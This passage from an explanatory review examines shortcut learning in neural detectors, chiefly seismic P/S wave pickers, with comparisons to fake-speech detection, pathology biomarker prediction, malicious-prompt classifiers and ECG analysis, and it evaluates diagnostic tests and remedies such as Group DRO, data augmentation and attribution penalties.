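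SKYNET's success doesn't identify the cause either, because SKYNET has a longer window, more layers and different training data. All of its training recordings contain both waves, so it too could have learned to rely on their order.

*Evaluating PhaseNet on Teleseismic Data with MsPASS* used much more distant earthquakes, about 3,300 to 10,600 kilometres from the stations. The table gives the results for P waves.

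| Network | Precision | Recall | Correct picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhaseNet, trained on Northern California | 0.603 | 0.041 | 4,564 |
| PhaseNet, retrained on distant earthquakes | 0.403 | 0.345 | 35,774 |
| A version about 120 times larger, also retrained | 0.466 | 0.425 | 44,840 |

Retraining raised recall by 741.5%. Precision fell because the retrained network made far more picks, about 89,000 compared with 7,600. Its scores are still low, partly because a pick counted as correct only if it was within 0.1 seconds of the analyst's time, and a network can find the right wave but miss that limit. In the benchmark by Münchmeyer and colleagues, PhaseNet's average timing error for P waves on GEOFON was 0.58 seconds even after training on that dataset.

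Retraining let the network adapt to every difference between the old and new data at once, so the improvement doesn't show that the original PhaseNet used a shortcut. Distant P waves have lower frequencies and different outlines, and their S waves arrive minutes later. The recordings in *Evaluating PhaseNet on Teleseismic Data with MsPASS* also had only one component, with zeros in place of the other two, and 40 samples per second instead of 100.

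PhaseNet found the P wave of the Chilean earthquake at every station, although none of its windows could hold the S wave as well. The absence of an S wave is therefore probably not the main reason PhaseNet misses 96% of very distant P waves. The lower frequencies or the missing components may matter more, and separating their effects would require changing one at a time.

### Telling a shortcut from unfamiliar data

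Fake-speech detectors classify a recording as a real voice or a computer-generated one. In ASVspoof 2019, a standard benchmark, the real recordings have longer silences at the start and end than the fake ones. A detector can use these silences to tell the two kinds of recording apart, much as a wave detector might use a neighbouring wave.

Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, drew the dependencies as a graph with arrows from causes to effects. The source of the voice, a person or a program, determines the label $y$ and leaves intrinsic traces $Z$ in the sound. It also determines incidental features $C_d$, such as the length of the silences. Other influences $C_i$, such as telephone compression, don't depend on the source. All three shape the recording, from which the detector computes an internal representation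 $h$ and then its answer. The detector has a shortcut through $C_d$ if two conditions hold:

$$C_d \not\perp y \mid \mathcal{D}_{\text{train}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad h \not\perp C_d \mid Z$$

The first condition means that silence and label are associated in the training data. The second means that the representation contains information about silence beyond what can be inferred from the intrinsic traces. A change in $C_i$, by contrast, is an ordinary distribution shift, which can worsen a detector's performance even if it has learned the right features.

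To test the second condition, the researchers added 4 seconds of silence or white noise to the recordings and measured the detection cost, a weighted combination of misses and false alarms, without changing the threshold. They compared two versions of one network, one trained with the silences left alone and the other with the silences often trimmed, among other changes. The costs below are for silence added at the start and are calculated from the published baselines and relative increases.

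| Training | Original recordings | Silence added to fakes | Silence added to all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silences left alone | 0.004 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Silences often trimmed | 0.203 | 0.30 | 0.18 |

The first network was almost perfect until the fakes had long silences too. Rubio and colleagues emphasise that its cost rose by more than 60 times its original value, but the ratio is that large mainly because the original cost was close to zero. The second network's cost on the altered fakes was higher than the first's. The last column separates the two more clearly, because adding silence to every recording ruined the first network's performance and slightly improved the second's.

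The network's input is only about 4 seconds long, so the added silence might have pushed most of the speech out of it. The second network's result in the last column is evidence against this, because that network could not have distinguished real voices from fake ones without any speech. Trimming alone may not have protected the second network, since its training also added echoes, background noise and compression.

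Telephone compression had a different effect. The GSM standard for mobile phones raised the cost by 81% for the first network and 68% for the second. Rubio and colleagues interpret similar losses across networks as a sign of an ordinary shift, and a loss concentrated in networks that learned from the biased cue as a sign of a shortcut. When they removed all frequencies below 2 kilohertz from both classes, every version performed worse, probably because this also removed real evidence.

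Elabid and Arar (2026), in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, separated the effect of silence in training from its effect in testing. They attached a small classifier to each of the 12 layers of a speech network with fixed weights, then trained and tested each classifier with and without the silences, in all four combinations. They measured the equal error rate, which is the error at the threshold where a detector wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects equal shares of recordings. For classifiers trained with silence, trimming the test recordings raised this rate by 6.3 to 19.9 percentage points, depending on the layer.

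Part of that rise could reflect a harder task, because the error also rose at every layer when they trimmed both the training and the test recordings. *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing* (2023) likewise reports that detectors retrained without silence still had difficulty with fake speech without silence. The classifier trained with silence should therefore be compared, on trimmed recordings, with one trained without it. Only the extra error of the classifier trained with silence suggests that it relies on silence.

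The same design would work for S waves. Seismologists could train one detector on windows that always contain both P and S waves, and another on windows that often contain only the S wave. They would test both on lone S waves, and on ordinary windows after filtering out the high frequencies that distant earthquakes lack. If both detectors did equally badly on lone S waves, those waves would be harder to recognise. If only the first did badly on them, while filtering harmed both about equally, the first detector would have a contrast shortcut as well as an ordinary weakness on signals that lack high frequencies.

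P waves arrive before S waves in almost any earthquake dataset, whereas the link between silence and real voices was an accident of one benchmark. The first of the two conditions therefore almost always holds for earthquake data, so only the second can distinguish one detector from another.

Elabid and Arar also found that changing what surrounds a target can alter how a network represents it. Their speech network normalises its early features over the whole input, so adding zeros to the end of a recording changes the features of the speech itself. For untrimmed recordings, the features at the fourth layer changed by 31% on average. Rescaling a window after removing a wave has a similar effect, but in their case the change happens inside the network.

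### Holding the other cue fixed

When researchers can't remove a cue, they can compare cases in which it is the same. A team led by the University of Warwick did this for networks that predict biomarkers, such as gene mutations, from microscope images of tumours. The study covered 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer, according to The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (2026).

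Biomarkers often occur together. In colorectal cancer, mutations in the gene BRAF tend to accompany microsatellite instability (MSI), in which short repeated stretches of DNA change length. A network can therefore predict a BRAF mutation from the tissue changes that go with MSI. The ASCO Post's *Research Suggests AI Pathology Models May Take Unreliable 'Shortcuts'* quotes the researchers warning that confusing the two could lead doctors to choose the wrong treatment.

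Testing subgroups separately can expose a shortcut, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 80 of 100 patients with MSI have the mutation, compared with 20 of 100 patients without MSI. A network that detects only MSI has an AUC of 0.80 across all 200 patients. Within each group, its output is the same for every patient, so its AUC is 0.5. Its accuracy is still 80% in both groups, so a tester who measured only accuracy would miss the problem.

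In the real study, performance fell substantially within such groups, for instance among patients with MSI or high-grade breast cancer. The grade is a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the tumour looks. The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* reports that, for certain tasks, the networks scored just over 80%, while the grade alone gave about 75%. Such similar scores leave little evidence that a network has learned much more than the grade, though they don't prove that it uses the grade. The fall within subgroups is better evidence of a shortcut, although performance might also fall because a biomarker's visible effects are fainter in some groups.

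For an S-wave detector, the useful subgroup is arrivals that closely follow another onset. It includes both ordinary S waves and P waves that arrive just after another earthquake, as happens in a swarm. A detector that uses only order would label them all S and have an AUC of 0.5 in this subgroup. A detector that uses the direction of motion should do much better, though the earlier shaking would make the waves harder to classify. Seismologists could study the effect of distance similarly, by comparing recordings with the same dominant frequency but different delays between P and S.

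The equivalent of the grade would be a simple program that labels the first onset P and the next one S. If a neural network hardly beats this program at telling the waves apart, the test recordings can't show that the network has learned the waves' shapes.

### Holding out a whole dataset

A shortcut may come from the quirks of a dataset rather than from one known cue. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested for this in programs that detect malicious prompts, such as requests for harmful instructions or commands hidden in an email that an AI agent reads. The study combined 18 public datasets, totalling about 105,000 prompts. Several contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a program could often get the right answer by recognising which dataset a prompt came from.

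The detectors were linear probes on the internal activity of a language model. In ordinary cross-validation, where every dataset contributes to both training and testing, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996. Fomin then left out one dataset at a time, trained on the rest and tested on the one left out. The AUC across the left-out datasets was 0.912. For the four language models in the main comparison, the AUC gap between the two methods ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

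Accuracy dropped much more on some datasets than on others. On one, it fell from 94.5% on test prompts from a familiar source to 69.1% when the whole source was new, while on another it fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. The gap also remained among datasets that mixed malicious and harmless prompts, so single-class datasets were not its only cause.

To look for the cause, Fomin trained a probe on features from a sparse autoencoder and checked how much each feature's weight depended on any single dataset. If $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ after training on everything, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its weight without dataset $i$, the feature's retention is

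$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

A retention near 1 means that the feature is useful whichever dataset is left out. If a feature's weight falls from 2.0 to 0.06 when one dataset is left out, its retention is 0.03. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 had a retention below 0.5, and Fomin classed them as shortcuts.

Yet removing all 14 features changed the AUC by only 0.1 percentage points. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that they cause the gap, and suggests that other features compensate for their loss. In another experiment, removing the directions that best identified the source lowered accuracy on left-out datasets by 1.75 points, while removing random directions had almost no effect. This suggests that information about the source overlaps with information about whether a prompt is malicious. Information about the P wave may be similarly hard to separate from legitimate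 evidence for an S wave.

Leaving out a dataset would expose some shortcuts in wave detectors, such as relying on arrivals being at a fixed position in the window. EQTransformer did this after training on the US National Earthquake Information Center's recordings. In LenDB, another dataset in the same benchmark, the first arrival also lies at about the same place in every 27-second window. Münchmeyer and colleagues consider this an unfair advantage for detectors that use the whole window.

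The method would miss a rule based on wave order if every dataset contained only complete recordings, with a P wave before the S wave. Fomin notes more generally that the gap looks too small when datasets are built in the same way. Instead of leaving out a region, a better test for wave detectors would leave out a kind of recording, such as all windows with a lone S wave or all earthquakes with a delay above 10 seconds. For heartbeats, the left-out group could be a rhythm that breaks the usual link between waves, such as atrial fibrillation, in which detectors have already reported false P waves.

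### What the data reveal before training

Some checks need only the dataset. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, introduced one called G-AUDIT, which gives two scores to each recorded attribute $A$, such as a patient's age or the year of an image. *Utility* measures how much the attribute reveals about the label $Y$, and *detectability* how well a network can infer the attribute from the image or signal:

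$$\text{utility} = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A), \qquad \text{detectability} = H(A) - H(A \mid \hat{A})$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and $\hat{A}$ is the network's prediction of $A$. The published scores also include a correction for chance. An attribute is a risk only if both scores are high, because a detector can't use a cue that it can't find in its input.

G-AUDIT was applied to 25,331 images of skin lesions labelled malignant or benign. The year had a utility of 0.052 and a detectability of 0.862, and the original height and width of the image scored about the same. These attributes probably indicate which camera or clinic the image came from. Age had a utility of 0.035 but a detectability of only 0.112. Skin colour was easier to detect, at 0.424, but its utility was 0.000.

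To test how much a utility as small as 0.052 could affect performance, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial mark to the images and varied how often it matched the diagnosis. They trained a network on each version, then tested it with the mark matching as often as in training and again with the mark always pointing to the wrong diagnosis. When the mark had the same utility as the real attributes, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This is close to a worst case, because the mark was perfectly visible and completely misleading.

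For P and S waves, the attribute could be whether another wave came earlier in the window. Suppose that both kinds of wave are equally common and that no P wave has an earlier wave in its window. If every S wave has one, the utility is 1 bit, the maximum. The utility falls to 0.76 bits if one S wave in ten has none, and to 0.46 bits if one in three has none, so the attribute remains a strong cue even with a substantial number of exceptions.

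When the label helps to cause the signal, G-AUDIT measures detectability with a separate predictor for each class, so that the predictors can't predict the attribute by first identifying the label. But if every S wave has a predecessor and no P wave does, each predictor can always be right by giving the same answer every time, without using the signal. The detectability score is then meaningless, and seismologists would need some exceptions in the data to get a useful one. They would also have to judge whether the cue is legitimate, since a high score alone doesn't make an attribute a shortcut, as Drenkow and colleagues stress.

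A more direct check is to train a model on the surroundings alone. In *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021) trained a model only on the length of the silence at the start of each ASVspoof recording. Its accuracy of up to 85% means little by itself, because about 90% of the benchmark's test recordings are fake. But its equal error rate was 15.1%, compared with 50% for guessing, so the length of the silence clearly helps to tell fake recordings from real ones.

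How much a shortcut helps can vary greatly within a dataset. *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (2026) used a group of models that each looked for one kind of flaw, plus a control model that used only the lengths of silences. The control model output the logarithm of how many times more likely those silences were in fake speech than in real speech. Its average output was above 2 for some speech generators and close to zero for others, which means silence was almost no help in detecting the latter. An overall score would have hidden this difference.

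For earthquakes, the simplest version would have a network classify each arrival as P or S from only the 10 seconds before it. Ending the excerpt at the arrival excludes the target wave without leaving a gap that might reveal the wave's length. Since the ground is usually already shaking before an S wave arrives, the network would probably do well, especially for nearby earthquakes. Repeating the test with shorter and shorter excerpts would show how much of the useful information comes from the P wave's onset and how much from its coda.

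For heartbeats, researchers could blank the stretch before every QRS complex, whether or not it contains a P wave, and test whether a network can tell which beats had one. If they blanked only the real P waves, the blanks themselves would give away the answer. In either field, a high score would mean that the surroundings contain enough information for a shortcut, while a low score might only mean that this particular network failed to find it. With either score, finding out whether an existing detector uses that information would still require a perturbation test on the detector itself.

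## How can a detector be made to learn the wave itself, and when should it use the surroundings?

Most training data for earthquake detectors favour a rule based on the order of the waves, because most S waves follow another wave in the window and most P waves do not. Researchers can add windows that break this pattern, change the network's input, or change how training weights errors. A literature search found no study that applied one of these remedies to a wave detector and then removed the neighbouring wave to check whether the shortcut was gone. Most of the measured results come from work on images.

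### Adding the missing windows

A window that opens between the P and S waves contains a lone S wave. In the earlier example of waves A and B, if half of all B waves appear without an A, the absence of an earlier wave favours A by only 2 to 1 instead of 99 to 1. Shape, at 3 to 1, then decides the label. But the presence of an earlier wave still favours B by 50 to 1, because A waves almost never have one. The detector would therefore recognise a lone S wave but still label the P wave of a second earthquake as S.

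Windows with several earthquakes supply the other missing case, an A wave that follows another wave. If half of all A waves also follow another wave, order carries no information about the label, and only shape can lower the loss. The earthquakes need to overlap in some of these windows, because if each one starts after the previous one's S wave, P and S still alternate and the network can learn the alternation.

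Training on windows with several earthquakes also helps a detector find small events. Dividing a window by its maximum shrinks a small earthquake beside a large one until it resembles noise, and a network trained on one earthquake per window learns to ignore the small one. During a swarm at the Hakone volcano in Japan, PhaseNet often missed such events. It found more of them after seismologists retrained it on artificial windows with two earthquakes each.

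Wang, Wang and Lu (2026) point out in *Toward Robust Seismic Phase Picking in Realistic Multi-Event Scenarios* that standard benchmarks contain few overlapping earthquakes. They built training and test data with overlapping events of unequal size and examined how detectors confuse P and S waves as the recordings become more complex. A detector that relies on an order rule should label P waves as S in these tests.

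Short windows exclude many neighbouring waves without any editing, but the choice of noise windows can still give the detector a shortcut. Ross and colleagues trained on 1.5 million windows each of P waves, S waves and noise. Every noise window began 5 seconds before a P wave, when the ground was usually quiet, so shaking before an arrival was a cue for S. Noise windows taken from the P wave's coda, with no arrival in them, would teach the network not to treat shaking alone as a sign of an S wave.

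Researchers can also edit recordings, replacing the P wave with noise in a random half of the windows and deleting its label. If they edit only windows that contain an S wave, the detector can learn to treat the seam left by the edit as a sign of S, so windows without an S wave need sham edits. Swapping the P wave for one from another earthquake breaks the usual link between the two waves' heights, but a wave still comes first, so the detector can still identify the S wave by its order.

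### Changing the signal that the network receives

Lomax and colleagues replaced PhaseNet's three raw components with five series that seismologists had long used in hand-written programs. Three are characteristic functions, one per component. Each compares the energy at a given moment, in several frequency bands, with its average over the previous few seconds, and so turns an onset into a sharp step. The other two describe the motion of the ground, where $Z$, $N$ and $E$ are the vertical, north and east components:

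$$\text{modulus} = \sqrt{Z^2 + N^2 + E^2}, \qquad \text{inclination} = \arctan\frac{Z}{\sqrt{N^2 + E^2}}$$

The inclination depends mostly on the wave's own shape. An S wave with a height of 10 on a horizontal component and 2 on the vertical has an inclination of 11°, and a P wave with a height of 1 on the horizontal and 4 on the vertical has an inclination of 76°. Multiplying all three components by the same number leaves both angles unchanged, so a large neighbouring wave can't alter them by changing the scaling, though the P wave's coda can still alter the S wave's angle.

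The other inputs do depend on the surroundings. A characteristic function responds weakly to a wave that closely follows another, since the recent average is already high. This is partly why Lomax and colleagues included the modulus, which preserves the S wave's height relative to the P wave. They also divided it by a standard deviation taken over the window. The inputs they chose on physical grounds therefore include the contrast that a relative-size rule needs.

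They trained both versions on Italian recordings and tested them on recordings from Italy, Switzerland and the Pacific Northwest of the United States. With only about 1,600 training recordings, the new version's F1 score for P waves was around 15% higher outside Italy. With larger training sets the two versions scored almost the same, as they did on Italian recordings. For S waves, the differences were small in most tests. Adding the raw components back to the five inputs changed almost nothing, except that S picks became worse with the smallest training set.

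Lomax and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to the characteristic functions, which look alike for onsets with very different frequencies. That would help a detector find an arrival in a new region, but not tell P from S. The experiment also couldn't have discouraged the network from relying on the order of the waves. Every training recording had both waves and every window started before the P wave, so the network never received an S wave without its P wave.

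Scaling is easier to fix for P waves than for S waves. If a program divides each moment by the average level of the preceding seconds, a later S wave can't change the P wave's scaled height, but the S wave's scaled height will still depend on the P wave before it. Dividing by the noise level from before the earthquake avoids this, but in continuous data the earthquake's start isn't known in advance. Another option is to keep the usual scaling and randomly enlarge or shrink the neighbouring wave during training, so that relative height no longer predicts the label.

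### Changing what training rewards

*Group distributionally robust optimisation*, or Group DRO, works on groups defined by both label and cue. For an order rule, there would be four: P waves with and without an earlier wave, and S waves with and without one. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, whereas Group DRO minimises the loss of the group that does worst:

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta)$$

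Here $\theta$ is the network's parameters and $L_g$ is the average loss in group $g$. In practice, training uses all the groups at each step and gives more weight to those with high losses so far. If a detector fails on lone S waves, that group's weight grows until the detector improves on it.

*Deep feature reweighting* retrains only the network's last layer, using a set in which all groups have the same size. This assumes that the earlier layers already extract the right feature but the last layer gives it too little weight. Another method, *Just Train Twice*, trains one network, then trains a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong.

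*SAGE* (2026) compares these methods on two standard image datasets. In Waterbirds, the kind of bird usually matches the background, and in CelebA, hair colour is linked to gender.

| Method | Waterbirds: worst group | Waterbirds: average | CelebA: worst group | CelebA: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer retrained | 92.9% | 93.3% | 88.3% | 91.3% |
| Group DRO | 89.9% | 92.0% | 88.9% | 93.9% |
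| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 93.3% | 81.1% | 88.0% |
| Just Train Twice, no group labels at all | – | – | 40.6% | 88.0% |

Researchers chose the settings for the methods in the first three rows using validation data with group labels. Without those labels, Just Train Twice had the same average accuracy on CelebA but half the accuracy in the worst group. Even when a method doesn't need group labels for training, someone still has to check the accuracy in each group separately.

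The results are much worse when exceptions are scarce. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, trained networks on sets of 800 pictures in which the shortcut matched the label 98% of the time, leaving eight pictures in each rare group. They also used a real medical set of ovarian follicles with a weaker link. They then tried to correct the trained networks, including with two methods that build on explanations:

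- A *sensitivity penalty* finds the direction in the network's internal numbers that represents the shortcut, then penalises the output for responding to it.
- *Counterfactual distillation* alters each picture until the network changes its answer. A teacher checks the result, and if the true class hasn't changed, the altered picture joins the training set with its original label.

The table gives accuracy in the worst group, using true group labels for the methods that need them.

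| Task (shortcut) | Uncorrected | Last layer retrained | Group DRO | Sensitivity penalty | Counterfactual distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 53.6% | 88.3% |
| Smile (watermark) | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 32.6% | 51.2% |
| Blond hair (gender) | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 55.8% | 52.1% |
| Cancer in tissue (hospital's colour cast) | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% | 68.7% | 45.9% |
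| Stage of follicle (size) | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

The uncorrected network for the squares had classified all of its rare training pictures correctly, apparently by memorising them. Retraining the last layer on the same pictures had little effect because there was hardly any error left to learn from. Retraining worked better on the follicles, where each group had 93 pictures. Delzer and Bender note that the method's inventors recommend fresh data for this step, and that reusing training data probably put the method at a disadvantage.

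Counterfactual distillation had an advantage because its teacher, a stand-in for a human expert, was a network trained on balanced data. The method was the most consistent by average accuracy over the groups, but on a second version of the cancer task it lowered the worst group's accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%.

Wave detectors should be easier to correct than these picture classifiers. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) lists three limits of group-based remedies: someone has to supply the group labels, rare groups contain too few examples, and multiple shortcuts split the data into even smaller groups. For earthquakes, the analysts' arrival times already show whether another wave came earlier in the window, and cutting windows differently can produce thousands of examples with only an S wave. The third limit remains, because order,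 delay and relative height, each split into two values, would divide P and S waves into 16 groups. Heartbeat detectors also face the first two limits, because blocked P waves are rare and LUDB does not mark them.

### Penalising attention to the neighbour

A researcher who knows where the misleading part of a signal lies can mark it and penalise the network for using it. Kraus, Steinmann and colleagues (2024), in *Right on Time*, do this for time series. They compute an attribution $e_t(x)$ for each sample $t$ of a recording $x$, using a version of integrated gradients, and add its square to the loss wherever the mark $a_t(x)$ is 1 instead of 0:

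$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \frac{\lambda}{D}\sum_{x}\sum_{t}\big(a_t(x)\,e_t(x)\big)^2$$

$D$ is the number of recordings, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A second version marks frequencies instead of times, for a misleading hum that runs through the whole recording. Kraus and colleagues report that the penalties made networks rely less on the marked parts in several datasets, including sensor recordings from a metal press. Marking each recording by hand takes experts a lot of work, but one mark can often serve many recordings. For an S-wave detector, the marks could be set automatically from the P arrival times.

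The penalty reduces a detector's reliance on part of the signal only if the attribution shows that reliance. In the earlier example, the detector labelled a burst as P because the ground was quiet beforehand, but the quiet stretch received an attribution of zero. Kraus and colleagues' version can also miss this reliance, because it multiplies the gradient by the signal's distance from a baseline. If the baseline is silence, that distance is zero throughout the quiet stretch, so the penalty there would also be zero and training would leave the detector's rule unchanged.

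Marking everything before the S wave would teach the detector to ignore the second before the onset. It would then have trouble timing the onset, which is a change from what came before. The penalty should also apply only to the S output, since the P output needs the P wave.

### What forbidding context costs

In the example of A and B, shape is right 75% of the time and order 99%. A detector limited to shape is therefore wrong on 25% of ordinary waves instead of 1%, and its average loss rises from 0.051 to 0.562. Group DRO would have the same result. With four groups that count equally, any reliance on order helps two and harms the other two, so the worst group does best when the detector ignores order and scores 75% in all four.

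The table compares three detectors. The third uses order only when the recording extends far enough back to show an earlier wave.

| Detector | Ordinary windows | Lone B waves | All waves, if one in ten is a lone B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Shape and order | 99% | 1% | 89% |
| Shape, plus order when available | 99% | 75% | 97% |

The second detector labels a lone B wave correctly only when it mistakes noise for an earlier wave, which happens one time in a hundred. It is still more accurate overall than the first detector until about a quarter of all waves are lone Bs, but someone who cares about lone S waves would reject it. The comparison also exaggerates how much accuracy a detector loses by using shape alone if real S waves are easier to recognise by shape than these invented ones. Nobody has measured how well PhaseNet could do with only shape.

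Removing a cue can hurt for reasons other than noisy shape. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020) shows that accuracy can fall even when the core features are sufficient and intact. When a model has more adjustable numbers than training examples, many solutions fit the data equally well. Removing a feature changes which solution training selects, and the new one may be worse for some groups. A seismologist who prevents a detector from using context should therefore check nearby and distant earthquakes separately, because a gain on one could hide a loss on the other.

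### Is using the neighbour an error?

The first argument for letting a detector use context is that human analysts use it. According to Park, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *An Explainable Phase-picking Model That Imitates Human Workflow*, analysts first look at a zoomed-out recording to decide whether a wave has arrived, then zoom in to time it. The zoomed-out view shows the order and spacing of the waves, which an analyst should use. The P wave also provides information about when the S wave should arrive.

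Ghosal, Setlur and colleagues (2023) make a more general argument in *Contextual Reliability*, using the example of a self-driving car. The car shouldn't always copy the speed of the car in the next lane, which might be running a red light. But if that car slows down, it may be doing so for a pedestrian the self-driving car can't detect. A network trained to ignore the neighbouring car everywhere would lose that warning, so forbidding a cue can make a system less safe.

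Delzer and Bender take the stricter view that a model should base its answer on the feature that defines the class. Their example, classifying follicles by stage, closely resembles the problem of neighbouring waves. Growing follicles tend to be larger, and this link is biological, unlike the accidental link between a watermark and a class. But experts define the stage by the layers of cells, so a network that relies on size will misclassify a large follicle at an early stage. Similarly, an S-wave detector should recognise an S wave when no P wave is visible, and should not report an S wave merely because a P wave has passed.

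False reports of expected waves matter because an absent or weak wave can be informative. Explosions tend to produce weaker S waves than earthquakes do, which helps seismologists tell the two apart. A detector that reported the expected S wave regardless of the signal would obscure this difference. If it placed uncertain S waves at the delay most common in its training data, it would also bias the calculated distance towards that of a typical training earthquake.

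The analysts' example doesn't fully answer this objection. An analyst who expects an S wave can still look at the ground's motion and conclude that none arrived. The ordinary scores don't show whether a trained detector can do the same.

A middle position is to let the detector use context only if the context's reliability is known and the detector still works without it. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) shows how to estimate that reliability in a new setting without new labels. It separates a stable cue, whose relation to the label is the same everywhere, from an unstable one. The method uses the stable cue to label the new data, imperfectly, and then uses these labels to estimate how useful the unstable cue is there. The paper proves that, with enough unlabelled data, this leads to the best possible classifier for the new setting, provided that the stable cue does better than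 chance and the two cues are independent once the true label is known.

Suppose shape is the stable cue, right 75% of the time for both waves, and order is right with an unknown probability $r$. The two agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$P(\text{agree}) = 0.75\,r + 0.25\,(1 - r)$$

If the two cues agree on 74.5% of waves in a new region, $r$ is 0.99, and the detector can use order as before. If they agree on only 50%, $r$ is 0.5, and order is useless there. This check doesn't require labeling any waves. But heavy noise can spoil both cues at once, which breaks the independence condition. The result is also an average over the region, so it can miss changes in the reliability of order from one window to the next.

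Ghosal and colleagues address that second problem with a two-stage method. It first identifies which features matter in the given context, then trains the model to rely only on those. For waves, the first stage could simply check whether the recording starts early enough to include a P wave.

The detector's score also has to mean what users think it means. In *Divide and conquer*, Park and colleagues show that the height of a standard detector's peak is neither the probability that a wave exists nor the probability that its time is right. Their separate model for whether a wave exists gives calibrated scores, so about nine in ten waves scored at 0.9 should be real. But the middle position needs more than calibration over all recordings. The detector in the A and B example was calibrated on its training data, yet it gave the wrong label a probability of 97% for a lone B wave whose shape pointed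 to B. Its scores would need to be checked separately on windows with and without the neighbour.

### Matching the detector to its use

An early-warning system has to act on the P wave before the stronger S wave arrives. At speeds of 6 and 4 kilometres per second, the P wave reaches a place 60 kilometres away after 10 seconds and the S wave after 15. A P detector that needs the S wave for comparison would lose those five seconds of warning. As Lomax and colleagues point out, a real-time system has almost unlimited data from before an arrival but very little from after it. Its training windows should therefore often end soon after the P wave, and its scaling should use only earlier signal. Earlier signal can also help it detect whether the ground is still shaking from a previous earthquake.

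A catalogue compiled afterwards can use both waves, as well as recordings from many stations, but it risks counting the same evidence twice. Suppose shape favours A by 3 to 1 but order favours B by 99 to 1. A detector that uses both gives odds of 33 to 1 for B. If a later program treats those odds as evidence from shape alone and multiplies them by 99 for the order, it gets 3,267 to 1. If the detector leaves out order and the later program adds it, order is counted only once, and a seismologist can see how much of the confidence comes from each source.

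Whether heartbeat software should use the surroundings depends on the diagnosis. In a regular rhythm, it can safely use the usual positions of the P wave and QRS complex to measure the delay between them. It can't safely use those positions to find blocked P waves, because the missing QRS complex is the sign of disease. Joung and colleagues' rhythm branch uses context in an explicit step, deleting P waves when it detects fibrillation, so a doctor can switch that step off and compare the results. If a network has learned such a rule in its weights, the only way to make that comparison is to change the recording or retrain the network.
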